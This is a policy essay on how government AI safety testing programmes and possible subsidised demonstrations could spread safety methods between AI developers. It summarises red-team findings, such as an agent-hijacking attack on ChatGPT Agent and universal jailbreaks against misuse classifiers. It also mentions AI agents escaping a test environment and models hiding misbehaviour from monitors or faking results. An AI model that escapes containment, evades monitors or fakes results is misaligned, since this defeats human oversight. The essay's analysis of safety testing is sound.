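Developers let officials in the United States and Britain examine unreleased models and their safeguards, and the officials tell the developer what they find. These officials have seen information that an OpenAI researcher could lose her job for sharing with a friend at Anthropic. Few government AI programmes set out to teach rivals, so most aren't demonstration programmes in the full sense. But the same four questions apply: who the host is, what the government offers, what the host must disclose, and what a rival can learn.

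### Confidential tests in the United States

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It would receive each company's major new models before and after release, and it planned to suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The government later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 CAISI also made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public couldn't yet use (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

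The developer is the host here, and neither announcement mentions a payment. It gets free testing by specialists in cyberattacks and weapons, and probably some goodwill from officials who can obstruct a launch. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that in June 2026 the government effectively took two Anthropic models off the market by putting them under export controls, then worked with the company on security before making them available again. The developer loses little by disclosing information to officials as long as they keep it secret, so it can accept the terms without a subsidy.

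Officials learn a lot from these tests. Developers often hand over models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers find out what a model could do if misused. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests on classified systems. But the announcements include no requirement to tell other developers anything.

A host can also withdraw. In September 2026 Anthropic didn't give its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. The institute could still examine the model later, but not in time for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

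### What the two companies published about their fixes

In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described what government testers had found. CAISI published a short notice that referred readers to their accounts (NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025)). The companies therefore decided what the public would learn, much as the owners of carbon capture technology did.

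CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer and visit websites on a customer's behalf. The testers found two new weaknesses, which they at first thought OpenAI's other protections would stop an attacker from exploiting. They then combined the weaknesses with a hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following somebody else's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

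Britain's AI Security Institute spent the summer of 2025 attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after each round of attacks. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its rules, and retrained its classifiers. By the end, a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before he finished.

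Anthropic gave government testers in the US and UK early versions of the classifiers that guard its models. One of the jailbreaks the testers found was serious enough that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of patching the flaw, according to its post *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The company encouraged other developers to work with the testers and share their own lessons.

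The table compares what testers received with what anybody else can learn from the two accounts.

| Subject | What government testers received | What a rival can read |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards under development | Working prototypes | That early testing exposed weaknesses in time to fix them |
| Models | Versions with some or all protections removed | That testers worked better with several versions |
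| Rules on misuse | OpenAI's internal guidance on biology; Anthropic's specific prohibited requests | That these documents exist |
| Monitoring | The reasoning of OpenAI's monitor models; the scores from Anthropic's classifiers | That this access made weaknesses easier to find |
| Design | Details of how the safeguards fit together | That one jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards |

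A rival can learn from this to give testers inside information, let them work for months, and fix problems while the testers are still attacking. That advice is useful and fairly easy to follow, but the rival won't learn how to build the monitor or what Anthropic's new design looks like. Both companies also had an interest in presenting the work as a success, and readers can't tell which weaknesses they left out.

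### How a confidential test can still help a rival

If a government team finds an attack that beats one developer's filter, it will naturally try the same attack when it later tests another developer's filter. The second developer may discover and repair a weakness without hearing that the first had the same one. CAISI and the British institute have both tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, so this may well have happened, though neither company describes a case.

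A tester can tell developers about problems much more easily than she can pass on solutions. If she has seen a clever safeguard under a confidentiality agreement, she can't give the next developer a copy, and may not be free even to hint that it exists. Platt Brothers, by contrast, could build one cotton mill's know-how into the next mill's machines.

Rivals could once learn more from the government's own reports. After testing OpenAI's o1 model, which came out in December 2024, the American and British institutes published an overview and a longer technical report (NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*). CAISI also published evaluations that found serious security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Other developers can learn from such reports which tests the government considers important and how a competitor did on them, but they learn much less about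 how to make a model safer.

In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. The order came amid concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*. Senator Ted Budd asked officials to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help later researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*). He also wanted the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, to work on the problem alongside CAISI, so he wasn't asking the government to publish everything.

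By November CAISI had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It still had no permanent leader and wasn't publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*.

The centre still publishes some guidance. In October 2026 it joined two security agencies in issuing ten voluntary practices for incidents that happen while a developer is training or testing a model. One is to confirm that the problem is contained before letting AI agents resume work. The practices draw partly on CAISSI's confidential tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Such guidance is probably the clearest way a developer's experience now reaches its rivals through the US government. It protects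 the developer because nobody can tell which company a lesson came from, but it also leaves out the details an engineer would need to build a similar system.

The centre also worked with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, on a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that many models identified a question as potentially dangerous but still answered it. Other developers can look for the same fault in their own models, but Scale keeps the test data private. NIST similarly uses data that developers don't otherwise have to grade models on a testing platform it opened in July 2026 (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Releasing more would make both tests worse.

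### The testing framework that the White House kept private

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on 2 June 2026, required officials to create a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". It also required them to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order provided for protection of the developer's intellectual property and ruled out a mandatory licence.

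White House officials finished the AI framework by the start of August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House went through the framework with a group of companies. It didn't plan to publish it, and only companies that took part in the process would get the details (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)).

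Smaller developers and those that release open models complained that they might lose customers. The framework reportedly applies only to closed models, which developers keep on their own computers. A company that lets anybody download its model would avoid the review, but customers might prefer a closed competitor that looked "government-approved". Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some of these companies didn't know whether they could submit a model at all. It isn't clear how many companies the White House consulted. Forlini's sources said a variety of smaller firms came to Washington for the meeting, while one of Nolan's said only a handful of companies were in the briefing room.

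Publishing the framework would probably have told these companies little about their competitors' safety methods, since it is a set of rules for dealing with the government. But it may contain some useful know-how. The government will reportedly hold submitted models in high-security environments, log access to them in detail and restrict which employees can use them. A small developer could copy those precautions if it knew exactly what they were. With the published framework, it could also prepare for a review before finishing its model, as the three companies that saw the draft can.

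The government has good reason to keep part of this secret. Hacking tests become less useful once developers can train on them, and foreign governments could use them to work out what American officials can detect. A column in Semafor argued that the framework's main use is to give the US government a head start on what is coming, which could help it with both cyberattack and cyberdefence. The column also suggested that critics were wrong to assume the government was keeping a proven safety test secret, because nobody has one yet.

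National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended the administration's approach by saying that he wanted a flexible structure for sharing information with industry, and that a formal regulation would be obsolete 48 hours after the government completed it (CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026)). His objection applies to rigid rules, but the government could publish flexible rules and revise them.

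The executive order classified the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. When reporters pointed this out, a White House official told Axios that officials weren't going to "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. The framework was still private on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The reasons for hiding a hacking test apply much less to the rules on confidentiality or to how officials choose partners for early access. ZEP's terms for carbon capture would at least have given every outsider a standardised report.

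### A nuclear filter for others to copy

The American project that most resembles a demonstration began in April 2024, when Anthropic asked the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, to test whether Anthropic's models could help somebody build one. They then developed a classifier that separates dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes the work, including Anthropic's current use of the classifier on conversations with Claude.

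In preliminary tests the classifier sorted 96% of conversations correctly. It caught 94.8% of the questions about nuclear weapons and didn't flag any harmless ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Real users may phrase their questions differently from the test questions, though Anthropic reported that the classifier also seemed to work well on real conversations.

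Anthropic was the host, and the government contributed knowledge that a private company can't easily obtain. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that any developer could build a similar filter with the NNSA. It presented this as its own plan, and nothing in the announcement suggests that the government required it.

Anthropic probably gave up little in the arrangement because much of the valuable know-how belonged to the government, as did the machines that Beuth gave to Prussian manufacturers. Anthropic would probably lose few customers if OpenAI had an equally good nuclear filter. All developers also have a reason to want their rivals' models protected, since a disaster involving one company's model would damage the whole industry.

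The Frontier Model Forum has a group working on shared tests and safeguards for nuclear risks (*AI-Nuclear Workstream*). Rivals can learn the general approach from the Forum, but each would still need the NNSA's help to decide what counts as dangerous. It isn't clear whether any other developer has installed a filter based on Anthropic's.

### Singapore's pilot, Europe's sandboxes and Britain's free tools

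Singapore has come closer to an ordinary demonstration programme, though not with the companies that build the most capable models. In 2025 its Global AI Assurance Pilot matched 17 organisations that use generative AI, including a bank and a hospital, with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms helped the organisations test applications they were already using or planning to use, and the organisers published what the participants had learned.

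Participants in the pilot found that they had to work out which risks mattered in their own setting, and that ready-made test data seldom suited it. They also recommended checking the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. If a hospital's program summarises a patient's records wrongly, the fault may lie in how it retrieved them. Another hospital could use this advice straight away. But a hospital loses very little when another hospital tests its software better, and the pilot didn't ask OpenAI or Google to explain how they train their models.

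The European Union's AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops or tests an AI system under the supervision of a national authority and gets advice on complying with the law. A sandbox can also offer legal protection that a subsidy can't. If the company follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority can't fine it for breaking the Act, although the company must still pay for any damage it causes.

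Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, the authority running a regulatory sandbox writes an exit report on what the company did there, the results and the lessons. The report would be useful to competitors, but the authority can publish it only if the company explicitly consents, and even the European Commission needs the company's agreement to read it. Without that consent, competitors have only the authorities' annual reports, which cover the sandboxes in general terms. A company with a valuable method can therefore take the authority's advice and keep the exit report private.

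The Act required every member state to have a sandbox running by August 2026, but the EU has postponed the deadline to 2027. Nobody will know for some time how many companies agree to publish.

Britain's AI Security Institute says it works with developers to inform governments about risks and to help the companies strengthen their systems. It also shares some of its own know-how through Inspect, its software for building and running tests on AI models, whose code anyone has been able to download, read and change since 2024. Inspect is rather like a demonstration plant, in that a small developer can use it to run the same kinds of test as a large one but must still work out how to fix whatever the tests reveal.

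The institute also funds safety research through grants, including the Alignment Project. The researchers who receive them mostly want to publish the new methods they develop, as academics did in the British carbon capture programmes. Anthropic is one of the project's backers, so a leading developer is helping to pay for open research instead of being paid to publish its own.

### Nobody pays a developer to open a guarded method

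As of December 2026, none of these programmes pays a leading AI developer to show rivals a safety method that it would otherwise keep private.

| Programme | Host | What the government offers | What the host must disclose | What a rival can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tests before release | Leading developers | Expert testing | Nothing to the public | General lessons from company accounts and official guidance |
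| White House framework | Developers of the most capable closed models | A ruling on whether a model is covered | The model, to officials only | Very little, including about the rules |
| Nuclear classifier | Anthropic | Knowledge of nuclear weapons | No announced duty | The general approach, through the Forum |
| Singapore's pilot | Organisations that use AI | A match with a testing firm | Findings for a public report | How to test an application |
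| EU sandboxes | Companies that an authority admits | Advice and protection from fines | Results, to the authority | Annual summaries, or more if the host consents |
| Inspect | The British government | Free software | The code | How to run the tests |

The programmes that deal with leading developers get them to reveal a lot to officials but little to each other, while the open programmes involve hosts with much less to lose. The US centre would also struggle to pay developers to share more with each other. It receives $10 million a year for all its work, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. That might pay for writing up a few methods, but it is unlikely to compensate a company like OpenAI for giving up a commercial lead.

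## Whether a subsidised demonstration could spread AI safety methods

Suppose a government paid OpenAI or Anthropic to show its competitors a safety method. The payment would do some good only if four premises held:

1. Developers guard some useful safety methods.
2. A subsidy can make up for what a developer loses by opening them.
3. Rivals could use what they were shown.
4. Rivals would choose to use it.

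All four conditions must hold for the same method. A programme achieves nothing if firms keep one method secret but their rivals want a different one.

Examples of undisclosed safety methods are fairly easy to find. Anthropic hasn't explained how it changed its training monitor so that models don't learn to hide misbehaviour from it. But a subsidy helps only if the reason for secrecy is commercial, and often it isn't. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that employees of some leading developers say off the record that their own lawyers' worries about competition law are a central reason companies don't work together more.

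Whether a subsidy can cover the loss from disclosure depends on the method. If a developer earned $50 billion a year and would lose 1% of that for two years if rivals copied a technique, disclosure would cost it $1 billion, a hundred times the annual budget of the US government's AI testing centre. Disclosing a filter for questions about bioweapons would cost much less, for the same reasons as with Anthropic's nuclear filter, and its owner might even gain by giving it away.

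The leading developers have large safety teams, so they could probably use most of what they were shown. Smaller companies might get less from a demonstration, like the Chinese steel plants that received Soviet furnaces but no instructors.

The weakest premise is that rivals would choose to use the method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much of the harm from AI falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers, which gives companies less reason to pay to prevent it. Still, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, which gives the premise some support. Customers can also create some demand. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build products on another company's AI and bear costs when it fails, so the AI's developer can charge them more for a safer system. In the model, competition between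 those businesses generally increases spending on safety. But it doesn't include catastrophic risks, which are the hardest to charge customers for.

In an invented example, a technique that stops models faking their results would earn a rival $300 million a year and cost it $50 million. The rival would adopt the technique as soon as it could, so the owner would want a very large payment to reveal it. A bioweapons filter would spare the public $500 million a year in expected harm. The owner might teach it for free, but the rival still wouldn't use it, because the filter would earn the rival $5 million and cost it $20 million.

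Methods that rivals want therefore tend to be expensive to get firms to share, while methods that are cheap to get may not be adopted. This is inferred from who gains and who pays, and nobody has measured it. The most promising exceptions are methods that prevent accidents that would be costly for the developer but that customers never see.

### Tests, filters and the protection of weights

The table rates three kinds of method. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has run a demonstration of this sort.

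| | Routine for testing dangerous capabilities | Misuse filter | Security for model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's commercial loss | Small | Small, unless the filter is unusually cheap to run | Small |
| Danger if attackers learn it | High for the test questions, low for the procedure | High for the classifiers, low for the general design | High for the details of a network, low for the general design |
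| What rivals learn by watching | A lot | Little beyond the published papers | A lot, if there were a site to visit |
| Rivals' ability to adopt it | High for large developers | High, but not for models that anyone can download | Low without help from data centre owners |
| Rivals' motive | Strong for containing tests, weak for finding more dangers | Weak without a rule | Strong against ordinary thieves, weaker against governments |

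To find out how well a model can hack, a developer has to let it attack something. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that the attack on Hugging Face began when about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from the closed environment where they were taking a hacking test. OpenAI then paused some of its training and slowed other development. Rivals have a selfish reason to avoid the same trouble, and a firm hosting a demonstration would lose little by helping them, because customers don't buy test environments.

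Engineers could learn more about containment by watching a test than by reading about one. They could see how staff check that the network is closed, what makes staff suspicious, and who is allowed to stop the test. The host could use an old model and a harmless target so that visitors wouldn't learn a new attack or what the host's next product can do.

It's less clear who should host the demonstration, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have had models break out of tests. Felstead (2025) suggests in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that developers should design and run tests jointly, partly because each has its own blind spots. Joint testing may suit containment better than having one company teach the rest.

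Rivals have less reason to learn how to find more dangers. A developer that finds one may have to delay its launch for further tests and could lose customers to a less cautious competitor during the delay, so some companies might prefer a test that finds nothing.

The misuse filter is also a weak candidate, in this case because Anthropic has already published much of the design. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system that needs less computing. The first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that is applied to the model's internal signals in every exchange. The second is a separate classifier built from a small Claude model. The system refused 0.05% of customers'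 queries, and testers found no universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

A competent rival could probably build a similar filter from these papers. The rival would lack Anthropic's training examples and the exact boundary between allowed and forbidden questions, but attackers would want those too, so a host couldn't show them to just anyone. The newer paper may already have done more for adoption than site visits would, because it explains how to run a filter with much less computing power.

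Understanding the filter wouldn't be enough for some rivals to use it, because anyone can download their models and run them without it. Just Security adds that users can cheaply undo the training that makes these models refuse requests.

It would be hard to find a method for securing model weights that is good enough to demonstrate. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND report for protection that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the most capable cyber powers. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at leading developers doesn't reach that level, so they have no method at that level to keep private.

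Existing data centre standards weren't written with AI in mind. For example, they don't define model weights as critical data or name events such as weight theft. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* says that developers and data centre operators either treat their sites like ordinary data centres or improvise. If they are all improvising, each has probably solved a few problems that the others haven't, so there may be more to gain from several partial demonstrations than from one by an exemplary firm.

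A host would lose little by showing rivals how it protects its model weights. It might benefit, since whoever steals a rival's model can use it to compete with both companies. Rivals have a motive to stop ordinary thieves, but less reason to pay for protection against a foreign government, because much of the damage from such a theft would be to national security and the precautions could slow their researchers.

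### What to offer a company that doesn't need the money

A grant large enough to interest a leading developer would be hard to defend to taxpayers, so a government may have to offer something other than a grant.

The subsidy could take the form of computing power. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) notes that the EU gives companies access to supercomputers and that Japan has subsidised projects that expand the computing available for AI. A leading developer would probably gain little from a public supercomputer, but a small rival could use one to install and test a method it had just learned. Felstead also expects shared computing to help smaller developers and to stop companies from neglecting safety for lack of resources. It therefore seems better to offer computing to the firms that adopt a method than to the host.

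*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* examines a subsidy that refunds part of what a business pays each time it uses a developer's model. The developer can respond by changing its fee and how easy the model is to adapt, which may cancel out the benefit. Similarly, if a government refunded small companies for using a leading developer's filter, the developer could raise the filter's price. Giving the companies computing time that isn't tied to one supplier would avoid this.

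One option in a RAND study of AI security rules is a government programme that authorises developers for federal use. A government could also use procurement to spread a safety method, by favouring suppliers that teach it and refusing to buy from developers that don't use it. The refusal would give rivals that want government customers a motive to adopt the method, which they otherwise lack. But a host that expects to win contracts because its model is the safest will be reluctant to make its competitors equally safe.

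Regulatory credit is riskier. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) describes a proposal by Ball (2025) under which developers could opt into safety certification by private bodies that the government oversees. A certifier could give a developer credit for teaching a method to others. If the credit lowered the standard that the host's own models had to meet, the public would face more risk from those models in exchange for the host's openness. Rewarding the host with a quicker review or less paperwork would be safer.

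Developers have asked the government for things they can't buy. In comments to the Trump administration in 2025, Google wanted federal law to override state laws on the most capable models, while Anthropic wanted the government to work with companies on much stronger security, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. Overriding state laws would be a very large concession in return for a demonstration. But only a government has intelligence about who is trying to break in, and sharing it would also make the host's weights safer. Legal protection for sharing would also be a small concession, if companies need it.

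### Does competition law forbid it?

An American court may condemn an agreement between competitors to restrict output without considering the reasons for it. Courts judge many other arrangements case by case, by their effect on competition. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes technical information about threats, weaknesses and defences from discussions of what each company plans to do. Developers can usually exchange the technical information with less risk, but the risk rises when they discuss launch dates, investment in training or what their models can do. A demonstration of a filter should therefore carry fairly low antitrust risk, as long as visitors don't also learn when the host's next model is due.

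AI companies have been cautious about cooperating, even on a problem they share. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of another company's model (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026)). But the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, has testified that because of competition law, members had to be careful even when discussing how to identify distillation, and hadn't discussed how to counter it. All the members would like to stop distillation, so their fear of competition law must be fairly strong if it keeps them from discussing remedies.

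Officials say developers are worrying too much. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has said any leading developer with a concern would get a meeting. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption from competition law (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Developers disagree about whether they need a waiver. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow one, while OpenAI's policy chief said current safety talks didn't need one, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

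Most of the specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. They were asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities, which is much harder to justify than teaching firms to use a filter. One specialist doubted that regulators could accept less competition for the sake of safety, because a Supreme Court decision about professional engineers arguably rules that out.

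A subsidised demonstration has two advantages over informal cooperation. According to Just Security, the agencies often take months to give an opinion on a proposed arrangement, which is too long to help engineers facing an urgent threat. But a demonstration takes months to prepare anyway, so officials could ask for an opinion while they negotiate the contract. Visitors can also see a method without promising anything about their own products.

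An opinion from the government wouldn't prevent private lawsuits. In September 2026, subscribers to four AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow development, arguing that it would make their subscriptions less valuable (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The case will probably make company lawyers more nervous about any meeting between competitors, even though it isn't about sharing safety methods.

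A bill before Congress would give developers a defence against such suits. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act covers sharing and assistance that address listed dangers, including biological weapons, serious cyberattacks and AI that people can no longer oversee or switch off. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those dangers. It would also need controls on any other use of what it learned. People who drafted an earlier proposal, and whose institute supports this bill, wrote the Just Security article arguing for it.

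Tests, filters and weight security would probably qualify for the bill's protection. A technique that stops models from faking their results might not, because it also makes a better product, so it would be hard to argue that its purpose is exclusively safety. The bill would then give the least protection to the methods that firms already lose the most by sharing.

Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Lawmakers were still proposing additions to the bill in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An American exemption wouldn't exempt firms from European law, which has its own ban on anticompetitive agreements and its own exemption from that ban. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust*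 (2021) examines how these rules apply to cooperation between AI developers.

### Could a demonstration do harm?

Some safety methods could also help developers build more powerful models. Software that finds faulty training environments makes a model less likely to cheat, but it also stops the developer from wasting computing on tasks that teach the wrong lesson. If every company learned how to do this, they might all move faster. The safety benefit may not outweigh the harm of faster development, even though a model that cheats is dangerous however fast the field moves. This concern is much weaker for filters and weight security, which add work without making a model more capable, so a cautious government could start with those.

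Large developers might also turn their own practice into the standard that everyone else has to meet. This could shut out newcomers, as American steelmakers eventually did. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have modelled their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They intend to go ahead without government oversight (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to rules written by a few companies "behind an antitrust waiver". One of the Chamber's specialists likewise warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

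A demonstration could make this worse by giving one company's methods the government's endorsement. It could also help, because newcomers are more likely to meet a standard if someone has taught them how. Much depends on how officials write the standard. If they specify how many attacks a filter must stop, a small company can find a cheaper way to do it, but if they require the host's two-stage design, the company has to copy the host. The government should also reserve places for companies outside the big developers' own groups.

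A showcase may reassure the public without teaching competitors anything. The host would choose what to show, and a politician who had funded it would want it to look good. The signatories of the White House's AI accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor could check that the host uses the method in its daily work and not only when visitors come, but this would not show that competitors had learned anything from the demonstration.

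A government could find out whether a demonstration taught anything by testing the visiting companies rather than the host. Its testers already attack the filters of several developers. They could do so shortly before the demonstration and again six months later, then compare the companies that attended with those that didn't. If places were scarce and officials assigned them by lottery, the comparison would be as good as the best evidence on factories. But there are only a handful of leading developers, so the comparison would have to include smaller companies to be very informative.

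### Four ways to design it

Officials could pay a host, build a reference system themselves, arrange disclosure to vetted rivals, or require every developer to use a method.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness | Method it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid host | Reaches know-how that only one company has | Rivals may not adopt it, and the best methods cost most | An unpublished training technique |
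| Public reference system | Has no disclosure loss | Officials may build a poor one | Test containment; weight security |
| Disclosure to vetted rivals | Keeps details from attackers | Leaves out whoever fails the vetting | The private parts of a filter |
| Legal requirement to adopt | Gives reluctant rivals a motive | Doesn't teach them how | A filter that already works well |

A paid host would suit something like Anthropic's change to its training monitor, though it isn't the best choice for any of the three methods above. Outside attackers would probably gain little from learning how the change works, and every developer needs models that don't hide their faults. Anthropic's engineers could teach it over a few weeks with a small model and some staged misbehaviour. Nobody outside the company knows what the change is worth, or whether Anthropic left it out of its post for commercial reasons,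 so an official should start by simply asking for it.

For securing model weights, a publicly built system looks better, because there is no exemplary firm to pay for a demonstration. NIST has drafted a reference architecture for AI data centres, which explains their main parts and how the threats to them differ from those to older supercomputers (*A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*). The next step would be to build a small data centre that follows the draft, let government hackers attack it, and invite engineers from every developer to watch. The site could also house a closed range for hacking tests.

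Japan's model cotton mills all had the same unsuitable rollers. Similarly, if all developers adopted a single security design with a hidden flaw, they would all be open to the same attack. The government should hire people who have run large AI data centres and test more than one design.

Sharing only with vetted rivals suits the parts of a filter that would help attackers if published. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share information about jailbreaks in a similar way, but neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up belongs to it. A government could vet companies itself, based on whether they can keep the material safe rather than on their size. Some companies would still fail the vetting, including a few whose filters most need improving. Officials could send those companies an instructor to fix the filter without giving them the examples it is based on.

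Of the four designs, only a legal requirement deals directly with rivals' lack of motive. In the bioweapons example, installing the filter left a rival $15 million worse off. The rival would install it if it expected a $30 million fine for going without. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that audits and fines increase safety spending without extra public money, although they reduce profits and could slow AI adoption.

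The FRONTIER Act, which Congress is considering, would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about those models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside verification, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). None of these duties would require a developer to adopt a particular method. In November 2026, one of the bill's two sponsors was rewriting it and might go ahead without the other.

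A requirement and a demonstration work better together, but a government that plans to make a filter compulsory should sign the teaching contract first. Once the rule is in force, a company that already meets it gains from every competitor that can't, so it will charge more to teach them. The host company will probably guess that a rule is coming, but it may still prefer to be paid for its method, because the government could otherwise describe the method in a regulation.
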